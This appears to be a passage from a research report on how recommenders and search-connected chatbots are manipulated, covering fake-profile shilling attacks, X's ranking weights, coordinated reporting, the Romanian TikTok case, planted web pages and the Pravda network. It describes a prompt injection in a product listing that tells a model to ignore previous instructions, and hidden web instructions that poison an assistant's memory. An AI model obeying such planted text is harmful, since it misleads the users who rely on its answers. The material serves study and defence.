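Unlike Community Notes, which looks for agreement between people who usually disagree, most recommenders find people whose tastes match a user's and show the user what those people liked. Someone with enough fake accounts can therefore make them appear to share a user's tastes, then use their fake likes to determine what the user sees.

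### Fake neighbours

The classic method is collaborative filtering, which predicts how a user will rate an item from the ratings of similar users, known as neighbours. Some people give everything four stars and others almost nothing, so the method looks at how far each neighbour's rating was above or below that neighbour's own average. It then takes a weighted average of these differences, in which more similar neighbours count for more:

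prediction = user's average + Σ(similarity × neighbour's difference) ÷ Σ(similarity)

Suppose four real neighbours, each with a similarity of 0.5, rate a film 1 star below their own averages. The weighted sum is 4 × 0.5 × (−1) = −2. Dividing this by the sum of the similarities, 2, gives a prediction 1 star below the user's average.

An attacker now adds four fake profiles, each with a similarity of 0.8 to the user, that rate the film 2 stars above their own averages. The profiles add 4 × 0.8 × 2 = 6.4 to the weighted sum and 4 × 0.8 = 3.2 to the total similarity. The prediction becomes (−2 + 6.4) ÷ (2 + 3.2), or about 0.85 stars above the user's average. For a user who gives 3.5 stars on average, the predicted rating rises from 2.5 to about 4.3.

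The four fakes outweigh the four real neighbours because they are more similar to the user and their ratings are more extreme. It would take 13 real neighbours like the original four to bring the prediction back below the user's average. Fakes have even more influence in the many systems that use only the most similar neighbours. If this system used the top four, all four would be fake and the prediction would be 2 stars above the user's average, no matter how many real people disliked the film.

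Researchers call this profile injection, or a shilling attack. It is a form of poisoning because the fake ratings enter the data the recommender uses to make predictions.

### Building and finding fake profiles

An attacker usually can't see a particular user's ratings, so the fake profiles have to resemble many users. In each of the four standard attacks, the profiles give the promoted item the highest rating (or a rival's item the lowest). The attacks differ in the profiles' other ratings, which disguise the profiles and make them resemble real users.

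| Attack | Other ratings in the fake profile | What the attacker needs to know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | Random ratings for an arbitrary set of items | Very little |
| Average | The average rating of each item | Item averages, which many sites display |
| Bandwagon | Top ratings for very popular items, random ones for others | Which items are popular |
| Segment | Top ratings for items that a chosen group likes | The group's tastes |

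The bandwagon attack works because nearly everyone has rated a few bestsellers, so fake profiles that rate those bestsellers overlap with most real ones. A segment attack targets only the users most likely to want the promoted item. To promote a horror film, for example, the attacker gives top ratings to well-known horror films, which makes the fake profiles neighbours of horror fans.

Some recommenders compare items instead of users. They suggest a film because people who liked it also liked films that the user has enjoyed. These recommenders are generally harder to manipulate, but bandwagon and segment attacks can still work. Each fake profile gives the promoted film the same top rating as established favourites, which makes the films appear similar.

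In research on these attacks, fake profiles typically make up 1% to 5% of all profiles. Fake profiles generated in the same way tend to resemble one another more closely than real users do, so a defender can look for such clusters and ignore their ratings. Min Gao and colleagues proposed a method of this kind in 2014. In a test on film ratings, fake profiles shifted ordinary predictions by 30% to 40%, but shifted predictions made with this method by only 5% to 10%.

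This defence is weaker against segment attacks because real horror fans also form a cluster and an attacker can vary the fake profiles, as operators of coordinated accounts vary their posts. If the defender sets a loose threshold, the filter will discard real fans' ratings.

### What X's feed counts

Recommenders on social platforms learn from engagement signals because the platforms rarely ask users for star ratings. A typical recommender predicts a user's responses to each post, multiplies each prediction by a weight, and ranks the posts by the sum.

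X is the only major social network that publishes parts of its recommender, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Engadget that an earlier release in 2026 was "redacted". On 13 August X added the weights it uses in practice, according to Antipov's Russian article *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times more than a like", 2026). The fullest account of these weights is *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post whose author used AI to help read the code. X can change the weights at any time, and Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reported a further change to the system by October.

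X's model predicts how likely a viewer is to respond to a post in each of about sixty ways. The table shows four of these responses, with the August weights and invented probabilities for one viewer.

| Predicted response | Weight | Chance that this viewer does it | Contribution to the score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Like | 0.5 | 4% | +0.020 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | +0.050 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 0.2% | +0.040 |
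| Report | −234 | 0.01% | −0.023 |

The total is about 0.087. If the predicted chance of a report rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the report line becomes −0.234 and the total falls to about −0.124. X ranks posts with negative totals below all others, so a small increase in the predicted chance of a report can push a post out of the part of the feed this viewer sees.

According to the blog post, the weights X released multiply the chance that a particular viewer will like or report a post, not the number of likes and reports it has already received. Many people divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are rare, so without a large weight they would hardly affect the score.

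Fake accounts therefore can't raise a post's score simply by liking it 468 times. They have to change what the model predicts for real people. One way is to behave like the people they want to reach. If 500 fake accounts follow football clubs, like football posts and then reply to posts about a certain candidate, a model that learns from their behaviour may predict that real football fans will reply to posts about that candidate too. This is the segment attack again, with replies in place of ratings. The published formula doesn't show how many accounts it would take, because that depends on the training data and on how many of the fakes X removes first. Engagement counts may also matter indirectly. X's description of the code from May 2026 lists them among the data the system attaches to each post, although this alone doesn't show that they affect the ranking.

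X then makes several adjustments to the weighted sum, some of which favour an operator with many accounts. If an author has four posts competing for places in a feed, the first keeps its full score, but the others keep 62.5%, about 44% and 34%. Four accounts with one post each avoid this penalty. A later step penalises posts that are too similar, but the operator can have a language model write four different ones. To help small authors get seen, X can also lift one post from an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around fifteenth place in a feed, which helps new fake accounts too.

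The code gives an operator good reasons to win real followers:

- Posts from accounts that the viewer doesn't follow keep only 75% of their score.
- They also have to pass 26 additional visibility checks, including a spam filter that X sets to catch as much as possible.
- If two accounts follow each other, the weight on a predicted reply to an original post rises from 5 to 20.

An operator whose accounts persuade strangers to follow them back gets all three advantages.

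### Coordinated blocks and reports

Fake accounts can also lower someone else's ranking. When Twitter (now X) published an earlier version of its recommender in 2023, the researcher Federico Andres Lois found that it kept a reputation score for each account, which fell when other users unfollowed, muted, blocked or reported that account. If a group agreed to take these actions against someone, the target's posts would appear less often in recommendations. Dark Reading's *Twitter 'Shadow Ban' Bug Gets Official CVE* quotes his complaint that this allowed "coordinated hurting of account reputation without recourse".

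The weakness is listed as *CVE-2023-29218* in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), a public catalogue of security flaws. According to the entry, attackers exploited it in March and April 2023. INCIBE's *CVE-2023-29218* (2023), the same entry in the catalogue of Spain's cybersecurity institute, gives its severity as 7.5 out of 10. Neither entry records how many accounts took part or how much reach their targets lost.

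The NVD has marked the entry as disputed since June 2023. Twitter replied that users should be able to mute, block and report, and that letting these actions affect the ranking was "a conscious design decision, rather than a security vulnerability".

Twitter had a point when it defended the use of blocks, because negative feedback is useful. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* welcomed the high weight that the 2023 formula gave negative feedback, since users could improve their own feeds by marking what they didn't want. But a block is good evidence of what the person who blocked wants to see, and much weaker evidence of what everyone else wants. A reputation score that applies to all viewers counts a thousand blocks as a thousand independent judgments, even if one person arranged them. Twitter's reply didn't address this kind of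 coordination.

The weighted formula from August 2026 is less exposed to mass reporting, because it subtracts nothing for each report and uses a separate prediction for each viewer. If a thousand accounts with unusual tastes report a post, the model could in principle learn that similar accounts dislike it, without changing its predictions for others. Attackers could first make their accounts resemble the target's audience. As *A Like Is Worth 0.5* notes, mass reports could still affect the model's training, or X's moderation and safety systems, which the formula doesn't cover.

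### Followers, floods and tempting posts

An operator with a limited budget has to choose between winning followers, making posts more tempting and inflating engagement. Experiments on real users would be unethical, so Truong, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying the vulnerabilities of the online public square to adversarial manipulation tactics*, compared these tactics in a simulation. (Truong also led the Community Notes simulations in the previous section.)

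The simulation starts with the follower links between 10,006 real Twitter accounts, which follow an average of about 180 others, and adds about 500 fake accounts. At each step, an account posts something new or reshares one of the 15 latest messages in its feed. The chance of choosing a message is proportional to its appeal, multiplied by its recency and by how often accounts followed by the resharer have shared it. Each message also has a quality between 0 and 1, which has no direct effect on whether people share it. Real accounts mostly post high-quality messages, while every message from a fake account has a quality of zero.

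The researchers varied three tactics:

- Infiltration is the chance that a real account follows any given fake one.
- Deception is the share of fake messages that have the maximum possible appeal.
- Flooding means sharing a message many times, so that it appears to have more engagement.

They measured the average quality of the messages in real users' feeds, compared with a network without fake accounts.

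| Tactic at its highest setting | Quality of real users' feeds (no fake accounts = 100%) |
| --- | --- |
| Infiltration (10% chance of following each fake) | Less than 50% |
| Deception (every fake message has maximum appeal) | About 70% |
| Flooding (64 times the engagement) | Less than 70% |
| Deception and flooding | Slightly lower than either alone |
| Infiltration with either deception or flooding | 40% |
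| All three | 30% |

Infiltration did the most damage, but its highest setting is extreme. With 500 fake accounts and a 10% chance of following each, the average real user follows 50 fake accounts and about 180 real ones, so more than a fifth of the accounts they follow are fake. Every test needed some infiltration, because in this model a fake account without followers reaches nobody. In the tests of deception and flooding, the chance was 1%, or about five fake accounts per user. The results support the claim that followers are valuable, but they don't show which tactic gives an operator the best return, because the settings don't represent equal effort or expense.

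In the simulation, fake accounts surprisingly did less harm to the network's average quality when they concentrated on winning followers among users with large audiences than when they won followers at random. The feeds of these influential users filled up with fake messages, which competed for the same few reshares, while most other feeds stayed relatively clean. Targeting one political camp also did less harm than winning followers at random, because the messages circulated inside that camp and rarely reached other users.

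However, an operator may care more about a particular group than about the average over the whole network. Someone who wants to influence Texan voters gains nothing from lowering the quality of feeds in Norway, and in the simulation the targeted group was worse off than under random targeting. Truong and colleagues note that they didn't study attackers with limited resources, who may have to choose their followers carefully.

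The model's main weakness is that its users see only posts shared by accounts they follow. Real feeds increasingly recommend posts from strangers, as X's does, and the paper acknowledges that this could change how well each tactic works. On a platform where a new account can reach thousands of people without followers, infiltration probably matters less and fake engagement more.

### Recommenders that read the description

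A shop or review site can now ask a language model to choose recommendations. The model receives a description of what the user has bought or liked and the titles and descriptions of candidate items, then picks the most suitable ones. Older recommenders relied mostly on ratings and made little use of an item's text, but the language model relies mainly on that text, which the seller usually writes.

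This makes manipulation easier. A seller can edit a title, see whether the item moves up, and try again, without creating fake accounts or false ratings and waiting for the recommender to learn from them. The change takes effect as soon as the model reads it, so most of these attacks are a form of evasion.

*GuardAgent* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2027), released in November 2026 ahead of a conference, studies how to detect title edits meant to manipulate recommendations. The tests used six existing attacks on item titles. Two add typing errors or stray punctuation, two swap words for near-synonyms, one adds a few positive words at the end, and one has ChatGPT rewrite the whole title. In the paper's example, the seller of a beginner's guitar replaces the brand name "Best Choice Products" with "Top-notch". The tests included only edits that had got the item recommended to more users.

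GuardAgent is a detector built on GPT-5. It starts with a short list of rules, such as a warning about exaggerated claims. During training it judges pairs of honest and manipulated texts, and after every three mistakes it compares what it missed with what it wrongly flagged and rewrites the rules. When it judges a new title, it applies the rules and looks up the three most similar examples from training.

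The researchers tested it on musical instruments from Amazon and businesses from the review site Yelp:

| Detector | Amazon: manipulated text caught | Amazon: honest text flagged | Yelp: manipulated text caught | Yelp: honest text flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language model with instructions only | 32% | 2% | 17% | 0% |
| Language model with similar labelled examples | 79% | 5% | 65% | 4% |
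| Detector of improbable wording | 2% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| GuardAgent | 88% | 3% | 68% | 1% |

The detector of improbable wording, a standard defence against strange-looking prompts, missed nearly everything. GuardAgent did best overall, but on Yelp it caught only slightly more than a language model given similar examples. Its main advantage there was flagging fewer honest texts.

GuardAgent was weakest on swapped words, especially on Yelp, probably because a business can call itself almost anything, so a synonym in its name looks no stranger than the original. The rewritten titles are a harder problem because honest sellers also use words like "top-notch" and improve their listings with ChatGPT. Whether a rewrite is an attack depends partly on the seller's purpose, which no detector can determine from the title.

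On Amazon, 97% of GuardAgent's flags were right, but half the texts in the test were manipulated. Manipulated listings, like harmful posts, would be rarer on a real site, so the share of correct flags would be much lower. It would be about 23% if 1 listing in 100 were manipulated.

Yang and colleagues also tried an attack that GuardAgent wasn't trained on, a prompt injection hidden in the description of a guitar tuner. The injected text is an instruction to ignore previous instructions and write that the tuner deserves the top ranking. GuardAgent caught every case, but the example they print is full of exclamation marks and capital letters and includes the words "NEW TASK BEGINS". They didn't test attacks by a seller who knew GuardAgent's rules, who would presumably write something less conspicuous.

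### TikTok and the Romanian election

In November 2024 Călin Georgescu, an independent, won the first round of Romania's presidential election. Romanian authorities sent the European Commission classified documents alleging massive disinformation campaigns on TikTok, amplified partly by bot networks. Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the result in December. The Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok the same month (DailyBusiness.ro, *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România*, 2026).

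TikTok's main feed depends much less on whom a user follows than the network simulated by Truong and colleagues does. It shows a video to some users, records how long they watch and whether they like or comment, and may then show it to more. Fake engagement can help a video through the early stages. Suppose a platform shows each video to 200 people, then to 2,000 more if at least 10% of viewers like it. A video that 6% of real viewers like gets 12 likes and isn't shown to more people. If nine fake accounts also watch and like it, it has 21 likes from 209 viewers, which is just over 10%.

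At the next stage, 6% of 2,000 real viewers is 120 likes, and the operator needs 89 fake accounts to reach 10% again. The effort grows with the audience, so in this example fake accounts are a cheap way to start a video but an expensive way to sustain one that people don't like. If 12% of real viewers had liked it, it would have passed both stages without help. (TikTok's real rules are more complicated, and these numbers are invented.)

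A popular candidate's videos can therefore receive fake engagement and still get most of their audience from genuine interest. The allegation about Romania is that coordinated accounts promoted Georgescu and that they caused TikTok to show his videos to many more people, and each claim needs its own evidence. A later section covers the separate question of whether those people then changed their votes.

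The first part has some support. Shortly before the court's ruling, Romania's president released some of the intelligence, which described payments to influencers and a large group of TikTok accounts that became active together in the weeks before the vote. TikTok also reported in April 2025 that it had removed six covert influence networks aimed at Romanian audiences during 2024, and presented this as evidence of the measures it had taken. But this count doesn't measure how many views the networks generated before TikTok removed them, or how many of the networks supported Georgescu.

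There is much less public evidence of how the recommender responded. Accounts that act together are a sign of coordination, but they don't show that the coordination changed recommendations. Paid influencers may also have reached voters through their real followers, without manipulating the recommender.

The Commission has not yet reached a decision on the election. On 8 October 2026, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that it was still requesting a large amount of information from TikTok, and that other European elections could provide further evidence about how platforms behave during campaigns. TikTok could face a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. According to DailyBusiness.ro, the Commission is examining whether TikTok met its duty to prevent risks of election interference. A decision on that duty would not by itself show whether the fake accounts fooled TikTok or how much effect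 they had.

On 6 November the Commission announced preliminary findings against TikTok's recommender in a different matter, the "rabbit hole" effect, in which users' earlier interactions lead the system to show them more and more of the same kind of material. Newsring's *TikTok riscă amendă de 6% din cifra de afaceri pentru practici periculoase* (2026) reports that this was the first time the Commission had concluded, even provisionally, that a social platform's recommender might break the EU's Digital Services Act. The findings concern how the system responds to ordinary users and don't settle whether fake accounts manipulated it in 2024.

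TikTok could help answer that by recalculating its rankings without the engagement from the accounts it removed, much as Nudo and colleagues reran the Community Notes code without its most active raters. A large fall in the predicted audience for Georgescu's videos would support the allegation, and a small one would suggest that real users had spread them. The estimate would be rough, because real users' later reactions depended on what TikTok had already shown them. Outside researchers can't run this test because it needs TikTok's internal records of who saw each video and why.

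## How are search-connected chatbots led to repeat false claims?

A recommender gives people a list of posts or products they can compare. A search-connected chatbot reads web pages for them and writes a single answer, so a page with false claims can influence people who never open it.

### From question to answer

A chatbot's answer takes five steps, and an attacker can interfere with most of them:

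1. The chatbot turns the user's question into search queries. An attacker doesn't write the question, but can spread an unusual name or phrase that people will look up and that appears only on the attacker's pages.
2. A search engine retrieves matching pages. The attacker has to publish something for it to find, or get a trusted site to link to it. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* describes how pages from a network of pro-Kremlin sites became sources for Wikipedia articles.
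3. The search engine ranks the pages. An attacker can use the methods that marketers have long used to move a page up the results, or pay for a prominent position.
4. The chatbot reads some of the pages. A planted page can contain a prompt injection, or it can simply state false facts in enough detail to look well researched.
5. The chatbot writes the answer. It may repeat the claim as fact, attribute it to a source, add a warning or reject it. The attacker has no direct control over this step.

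Users can make the attacker's job easier by asking slanted questions. In a 2025 study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation, ChatGPT cited Russian sources nearly three times as often when the question had a manipulative slant as when it was neutral, according to The Insider. People who half believe a rumour are probably more likely to ask about it in a slanted way.

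### One false article in first place

Researchers have difficulty measuring the effect of a planted page on the real web, because they don't control the search engine and can't easily tell whether a model found an answer or remembered it. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) avoided both problems by having GPT-5 invent four small webs, with a total of 77 sites and 15,476 articles about laws, companies and events that don't exist. They discarded any question that GPT-5 answered correctly without searching in at least two of four attempts, which left 587 questions.

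Six OpenAI models answered each question ten times with normal search results and ten times with a false article as the top result. The accurate articles remained available in both conditions. The models could search and open articles for up to 100 rounds, and were instructed to be sceptical and compare sources.

One question was about the maximum fine under an invented law on AI agents. At least four articles gave the right figure, $2.5 million. The planted article gave $8.7 million, cited a made-up study, and called $2.5 million a common mistake based on an early draft. GPT-4o searched once, read the planted article and answered $8.7 million with 90% confidence. GPT-5 sometimes read five or six articles, including accurate ones, and still gave the wrong figure.

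| Model | Correct with normal results | Correct with one false article in first place |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |

The false article reduced the number of correct answers from GPT-5 by 72% and from GPT-4o by 86%. Two smaller models, o4-mini and o1-mini, got almost nothing right with or without the article.

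The models searched only slightly more when the sources conflicted. GPT-5 averaged 6.45 searches and page reads per question with normal results and 6.61 with the false article. The models' stated confidence stayed high while their accuracy fell sharply. More searching wouldn't always have helped. On one question about the order of events, GPT-5 made 162 searches and page reads and still got the order wrong.

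People did far better with the same search tool. On a sample of 50 questions from one of the four webs, their accuracy fell only from 98% to 93%, a difference of two or three questions. The researchers present this as a check that the questions were answerable, and it shows little more than that, because the participants knew that the world was invented and that some articles might be false. Each question also came up in both conditions, so an earlier answer may have helped with a later one.

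Shah and Ozgur suspect that the models treat a high rank as evidence of truth, but they didn't test this directly. They compared a false article in first place with no planted article, and never tried putting the same article in fifth or tenth place, so some of the damage may come from the article's text rather than its position. The planted article in their example explained why the true figure was supposedly wrong, while the accurate articles had no reason to mention the false figure.

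The models couldn't rely on information from their training because the setting was invented, which made the test harder for them than real use. But the attacker had only one page, which made the test easier, since a real attacker can publish hundreds. Commercial chatbots may also have safeguards that the tested models lacked.

All six models that Shah and Ozgur tested date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may do better. The closest results for 2026 models come from the fact-checking tests by Wang, Zhang and colleagues described earlier, in which altering one of three documents lowered accuracy. The task was different and the models didn't do their own searching, but the results suggest that newer models still have the same weakness.

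### The Pravda network

LLM grooming means publishing material in bulk so that language models will learn or retrieve it. The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that copy material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers and publish it in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimated that the network publishes at least 3.6 million articles a year. Few people read the articles, and one of the network's English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month.

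These figures come from NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), which argues that the network writes for machines. It quotes John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who told a conference there that spreading Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". The network's tiny readership fits this theory, but could also mean that a contractor is being paid by the article. Dougan's boast shows that he hoped to influence AI, but doesn't show that he succeeded.

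NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims that the network had spread, using three differently worded prompts for each. Of the 450 answers, 33% repeated the claim, 48% refuted it and 18% did neither. For example, six of the ten chatbots explained why Ukraine's president had banned Donald Trump's social network, Truth Social, although he had not banned it and the app had never been available in Ukraine.

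Only 56 of the answers, or 12%, linked to the network's pages. The network copies its material from other outlets, so chatbots may have found the same claims elsewhere. The 33% therefore measures how often chatbots repeated claims the network had spread, whether or not the network was the reason.

A few weeks later, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reported a very different result. The researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern, using four separate instances of each chatbot in each city. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported the false claim and 34 (8%) cited the Pravda network. Only four of those 34 used the network's pages to support the claim. Most of the others warned that it was unverified or linked it to disinformation, but about a third presented the network's pages as one side of "conflicting reports".

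The researchers concluded that the chatbots had run into data voids, and that grooming had little to do with it. They argued that if flooding the web worked in general, chatbots would cite the network on all kinds of topics. Instead, all 34 citations came in response to questions about obscure claims, 14 to NewsGuard's very specific questions and 20 to the researchers' own. The researchers also asked about false claims that major outlets had widely debunked, and those questions produced no citations of the network.

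The two explanations are more compatible than this suggests. As Riddle points out, disinformation can be expected to do best on obscure topics until someone rebuts it. A data void explains why a planted page appears in the results, but not why someone planted it. Alyukov and colleagues reply that a campaign aimed at data voids would concentrate on niche subjects, while Pravda republishes almost everything. But a network that republishes almost everything doesn't have to predict which topics will become data voids, because it will probably already have pages on them.

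The evidence so far supports a modest version of the grooming theory. Publishing false claims in bulk can get them into chatbot answers when little else is available on a topic, but it doesn't seem to affect answers on well-covered topics. These audits can't show whether the network's articles have changed what models learn in training, a question covered in the next section.

### Why the audits disagree

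Later audits have produced a wider range of results. Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, describe the largest, in which an automated system generated 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine and collected nearly 90,000 answers from five models. Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, reports on a test by Demos, a British think tank, that used claims from a fake Russian human rights organisation under EU sanctions. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), GDI chose topics that Kremlin-aligned sites cover and mainstream outlets don't. The joint NPR and NewsGuard test mentioned in the first section, detailed in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, covered 15 false narratives from Russia, China and Iran.

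| Audit | Questions and systems | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 claims, three prompts each, ten chatbots | 33% repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 questions, four chatbots | 5% supported the claim |
| NPR, July 2026 | 30 questions, six chatbots | About 75% debunked the claim |
| Nilsson-Julien on Demos, July 2026 | 50 claims, five models | 17% could serve the propagandists; 52% rejected the claim |
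| GDI, October 2026 | Data-void topics, two models | About 70% repeated the claim, with or without a warning |
| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | 6,000 questions, five models | Under 10% agreed with Kremlin narratives |

An audit's result depends heavily on the choice of questions. Suppose a chatbot repeats a false claim in 40% of its answers on obscure topics and 2% on well-covered ones. The overall rate would be about 32% if four-fifths of the audit's questions were about obscure topics, but about 6% if a tenth were. In their much larger sample, Greene and Shapiro found that the rate fell further when the questions came from ordinary news about Ukraine instead of propaganda.

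NewsGuard also used prompts that most users wouldn't. For each claim, it asked one neutral question, asked another that assumed the claim was true, and posed once as a propagandist trying to get false material written. The third prompt is a fair test of whether a chatbot will help someone write falsehoods, but it is weak evidence of what an ordinary user will read.

But the choice of questions can't explain the whole gap between 33% and 5%, because Alyukov and colleagues took five of their 13 questions from NewsGuard and wrote five more about equally obscure claims.

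Differences in scoring probably explain some of the rest. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a caveat urging caution, while Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim. They also accuse NewsGuard of counting answers that flagged the claim as disinformation. That accusation is slightly overstated, because NewsGuard's published rules count an answer as a debunk if it classifies the claim as misinformation.

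GDI's 70% likewise includes answers that repeated a claim and then cast doubt on it. Claude Sonnet 5 presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it, or about 20% of all its answers. For Mistral Large, the figures were 48% and about 34%. When GDI asked whether Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it hadn't, Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it could find no independent confirmation. GDI counted this as repeating the claim, though the answer would leave a reader well informed.

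Other caveats are nearly useless because they appear so late. When NPR asked Meta AI whether thousands of wounded Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally, the chatbot answered that the French magazine *Le Point* had reported it. The magazine had never published such a story, and the claim came from a video impersonating it. Meta AI didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it couldn't find official confirmation.

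Audits also test different products. Demos used models that developers access directly, including one that OpenAI has since retired and was never the standard ChatGPT. NewsGuard's average gives little-used chatbots as much weight as popular ones. In NewsGuard's August 2025 audit, Inflection's chatbot repeated false claims 57% of the time, Perplexity 47% and Gemini 17%, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025). Weighting by number of users would probably have lowered the average.

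The age of a claim may matter most. False claims often spread before accurate reporting exists for a chatbot to find, as in the Talarico case. NewsGuard (2025) noted this problem after a June 2025 audit covering the war between Israel and Iran. NPR's narratives had first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, so fact-checkers had had months to address some of them. An audit can also change the results of the next one. NewsGuard published its findings on 6 March 2025, and Alyukov and colleagues reused five of its questions on 22 April, when the chatbots could have retrieved NewsGuard's corrections.

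Researchers disagree about whether the language of the question matters. ISD found that it had little effect on how often chatbots cited Russian state sources. But the Policy Genome project, which asked chatbots about the war in Ukraine, found that language affected how likely an answer was to contain propaganda (Euronews, 2026). Lin and Blachez (2026), in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, found that chatbots repeated pro-China falsehoods more often in Mandarin (33% of answers) than in English (24%). These findings don't necessarily conflict, since a language in which one government controls most of the news will have more data voids than one in which many outlets compete.

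Most of the audits also cover fewer questions than their answer counts suggest. The 416 answers collected by Alyukov and colleagues came from 13 questions, and three of the four chatbots nearly always gave the same verdict when a question was repeated. Repeating a question shows how consistent a chatbot is, but not how it would handle other claims. Greene and Shapiro's 6,000 questions largely solve this problem, but their scoring was automated and can repeat the same mistake across thousands of answers.

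The best estimate is therefore that a leading chatbot repeats a false claim well under 10% of the time when asked about a well-covered part of the war in Ukraine. The risk is several times higher for new or obscure claims, and no single figure describes it well.

### Chatbots, summaries and search results

To check whether chatbots are worse than the search engines people used before, NPR collected ordinary search results for its 30 questions. It counted a results page as a failure only if every relevant link uncritically repeated the false claim. This test is lenient on search engines, because a page with nine false links and one good one passes, even though many users would never click on the good one. Chatbots still failed completely less often than the search engines.

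The AI summaries above search results failed more often than the links below them. Google's AI Overview debunked most of the claims, but Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to debunk most of those they addressed. NPR judged the links more leniently than the summaries, but the summaries also did worse than chatbots, which were judged by the same standard as the summaries. NPR doesn't establish why, but a summary has to appear within moments of a search, so it may be based on less reading than a chatbot's answer.

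Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the "failed" answers included useful context and links. The first point is reasonable, since few people ask about a particular Taiwanese petition. But rare questions about recent rumours are the kind an attacker would target.

Readers can't always check an answer by following its links to sources. NPR cites a Washington University in St. Louis study in which the cited sources did not support about one in nine factual claims in AI Overviews. Most of these claims lacked a citation, and a small fraction were fabricated.

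### Fewer refusals, more errors

Chatbots used to decline many questions about the news. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports what happened after developers connected them to web search:

| Response to a prompt about a false news claim | August 2024 | August 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeated the claim | 18% | 35% |
| Gave no answer | 31% | 0% |
| Refuted the claim | 51% | 65% |

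False answers rose from 18% to 35%, but correct answers also rose by 14 percentage points. Refusals fell by 31 points. If the chatbots handled all the other prompts as before, roughly 17 of those points became errors and 14 became corrections, so the chatbots were wrong slightly more often than right on questions they had previously declined. Whether users benefited depends on how much worse it is to be misinformed than to get no answer, and on where they would have looked instead.

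The size of the increase also depends on the months compared, because NewsGuard chooses new claims for each audit and their difficulty varies. The 11 chatbots it tested repeated false claims 28% of the time in June 2025 but 20% in July, according to NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025). Comparing August 2024 with July 2025 would have shown almost no change. In January 2026 the rate was just over 28%, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), so some increase since 2024 seems real.

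Refusals also explain most of the difference in how often Chinese and Western chatbots fail to debunk pro-China falsehoods. Lin and Blachez (2026) report in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail* that seven Chinese chatbots failed 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. But the Chinese chatbots gave no answer 24% of the time and the Western ones only 0.5%, according to Mediaweek's *Study* (2026). Subtracting the refusals leaves 29% and 23.5%, so the two groups repeated the false claims at fairly similar rates. Censorship is a real problem for someone who wants to know about Taiwan, but it is a different problem from chatbots being misled into repeating false claims.

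NewsGuard has a commercial interest in these results. It licenses its ratings of news sites and its database of debunked claims to AI companies, which are more likely to buy them if chatbots look unreliable. NewsGuard's *Two Data Filters Appear Able to Protect LLMs from Russian ‘Infection’* (2025) reports that leading chatbots repeated Russian falsehoods in 20% of answers, while a model using the company's data repeated none. But whenever a question matched a claim in the database, the model also received NewsGuard's debunk. The test shows that a model can use a correction it is given, but not how it would handle a claim NewsGuard hadn't yet catalogued.

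NewsGuard's headline rates are a better guide to how chatbots handle difficult prompts than to how often ordinary users read falsehoods. That does not make its findings wrong. NewsGuard publishes its scoring rules, and NPR analysed the answers itself in their joint test, which was fairly favourable to chatbots.

### Pages written for chatbots

A growing industry helps companies get chatbots to recommend their products. This work, called generative engine optimisation, adapts methods that marketers developed for search engines. According to Nilsson-Julien, it includes writing new pages for language models and editing existing material on Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia.

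Some of this is harmless. A hotel that clearly lists its prices and opening dates helps chatbots give guests accurate answers. But suppose a mattress company sets up ten review sites under different names, each of which ranks its mattress first. A chatbot asked for the best mattress may find ten lists that agree and report a consensus. Many shopping questions are close to data voids, because sellers all write about their own products and few people have tested enough of them to compare.

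Propagandists can use the same methods. Demos attributes the visibility of the fake human rights organisation partly to "hundreds of little technical details" that its operators set up around its documents. All five models in the test cited it favourably at least once. Carl Miller, one of the researchers, worries that optimisation companies are rapidly developing a skill that others could easily turn to hostile uses, though he stresses that the researchers don't accuse these companies of working for states.

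Another method targets an assistant's memory. Some assistants keep notes about a user between conversations, such as a preference for short answers. A web page might contain hidden instructions for any assistant reading it to remember a certain accounting firm as a trusted source. If the assistant follows them, it may recommend that firm weeks later, in a conversation where it reads no planted page. Microsoft warned about such hidden instructions in 2026.

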